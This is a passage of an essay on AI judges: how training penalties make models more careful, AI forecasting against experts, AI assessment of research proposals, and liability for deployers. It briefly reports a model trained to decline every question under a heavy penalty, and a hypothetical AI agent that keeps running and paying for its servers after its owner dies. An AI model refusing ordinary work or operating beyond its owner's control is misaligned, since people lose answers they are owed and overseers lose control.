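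Mohamadi and colleagues also penalised wrong answers during training, which worked far better than stating the penalty in a prompt. A small model trained on logic puzzles with no penalty got about 15% of them wrong and almost never declined to answer. With a penalty of one point, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it learned to decline everything. On maths problems, a penalty of 10 reduced a different model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model declined to answer a third of the time.

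### A reward that has already done its work

A stake affects a judge only while the judge has it, but the effect of a training reward lasts after the reward stops. The legislators in the conscription study changed their votes soon after their sons became too old for the draft. The models had no stake when they answered the test questions, because no points were on offer, but they kept the careful habits that training had rewarded.

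Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on maths problems with penalties that varied from 0 to 10, and stated the penalty in each prompt. If the model had learned to respond to the stakes, it should have become much more cautious as the penalty rose, but the rate at which it declined to answer rose by only 8 percentage points over the whole range. Among models each trained with a single fixed penalty, the rate differed by 34 points.

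A human judge who would suffer for a mistake has a reason to take more care over a serious case, such as a murder, than over a parking fine. An AI judge with nothing at stake may be about as careful with one as with the other, so the deployer has to decide which cases need more reasoning or a differently trained judge.

### Forecasts and research proposals

With nothing at stake, AI systems can now judge some questions about as well as experts, though they do badly on others. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, still clearly beat the bots, by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points, a statistical tie (*p* = 0.935). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters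 on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on different questions.

Research is harder for AI judges to assess. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another experienced researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. There were only 92 pairs, so the model's true rate could be from about 50% to 70%.

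The models gained nothing from either task, so a missing stake can't explain why they did well on one and badly on the other. The reason might be that every forecasting question eventually has a known answer, which developers can learn from. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how developers give a bot only the information available before some past event, see what it predicts, change its instructions and run it again. Nobody has a comparable record of which research proposals deserved to win. Baig and colleagues used researchers' preferences as the answer key, so a model that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong.

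Judges of research are also often too lenient, but leniency doesn't explain this result. A lenient judge will pass too many proposals when assessing them one at a time, but must still choose when comparing two. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, recognised all the proposals that experts considered sound but caught only 5% of those they considered unsound. Under harsher instructions, it caught 56% of the unsound proposals but recognised only 74% of the sound ones.

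The two tasks differ in other ways that could matter as much as the answer key:

- Forecasting rewards research. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that AI has worse judgement than people but can do a week of their research in half an hour. One bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. There may be much less to look up about a new research idea.
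- The forecasting bots may have worked harder. A reader who commented on *TASTE* thought that Fable 5 had used very few tokens and couldn't search the web, and that the human researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.
- The forecasting result is for a team of the best. When Wilson combined all 274 bots, they trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

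If the reader is right about the tokens, Fable 5's result may partly reflect carelessness that the researchers built into the test. They could find out by giving the model a search tool and more time to reason. Testing whether the answer key matters would take longer. Researchers could fund both proposals in each pair, agree in advance on what counts as success, and see whether models learned to pick winners once they had enough results to train on. I expect the answer key matters a good deal, but these two results don't establish that.

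Developers of forecasting bots also have a stake in their bots being right. One company, FutureSearch, bets on questions where its AI disagrees with the market, and Hindustan Times reports that its $100,000 had grown by 6% since June. The AI has no use for the money, but the bets give the company good reason to pay for more research.

### Putting the stake on the deployer

Liability could give the deployers of AI judges a similar reason. Suppose a company judges boiler disputes, and an extra £2 of computation per case would reduce wrong verdicts from 20% to 10%. If the company never pays for a wrong verdict, it saves £2 a case by leaving the judge as it is. If it had to pay £1,000 for each wrong verdict, the extra computation would save it an average of £100 a case in payments. Any payment above £20 per wrong verdict would make the £2 worth spending.

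Liability for only one kind of mistake would bias the company. If landlords can afford to sue and residents can't, the company's cheapest option is to deploy an AI judge that favours landlords. It is also hard to show that a verdict was wrong. If nobody can show this, a court can still ask whether the company took reasonable care, for example by testing the judge for bias and giving it enough computation to read the whole file.

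Liability also requires someone to sue. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship, which a court can arrest and sell when its owners are out of reach. They suggest that courts could similarly seize the agent's funds or "arrest" its software. An AI judge that works for a court or an arbitration service has a known operator, so ordinary liability should usually be enough.

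Responsibility can also fall on the person who signs the verdict, as it does with the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. This gives the human arbitrator a reason to read the file, but that reason weakens as the AI's drafts improve. Suppose being right is worth £500 to a reviewer. If the drafts are right half the time, a review that catches every mistake is worth £250 per case. If they are right 95% of the time, it is worth £25, and the reviewer may well sign without reading. An organiser could test reviewers by slipping in some drafts with known mistakes. It could also train the AI judge to answer "I don't know", as Mohamadi and colleagues did with their models, and have people decide those cases from the start.

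An appeal gives the job of finding mistakes to the losing side, which has the most to gain from finding one. The appeal should go to a different judge, since an AI judge may change its verdict just because somebody argues with it. Appeals will mostly correct mistakes that hurt people who can afford to appeal. A landlord facing a £30,000 bill will probably pay a lawyer to look for errors, while a household that stands to lose £2,500 may not. Making the deployer pay for every successful appeal would help the household and give the deployer another reason to get the verdict right the first time.
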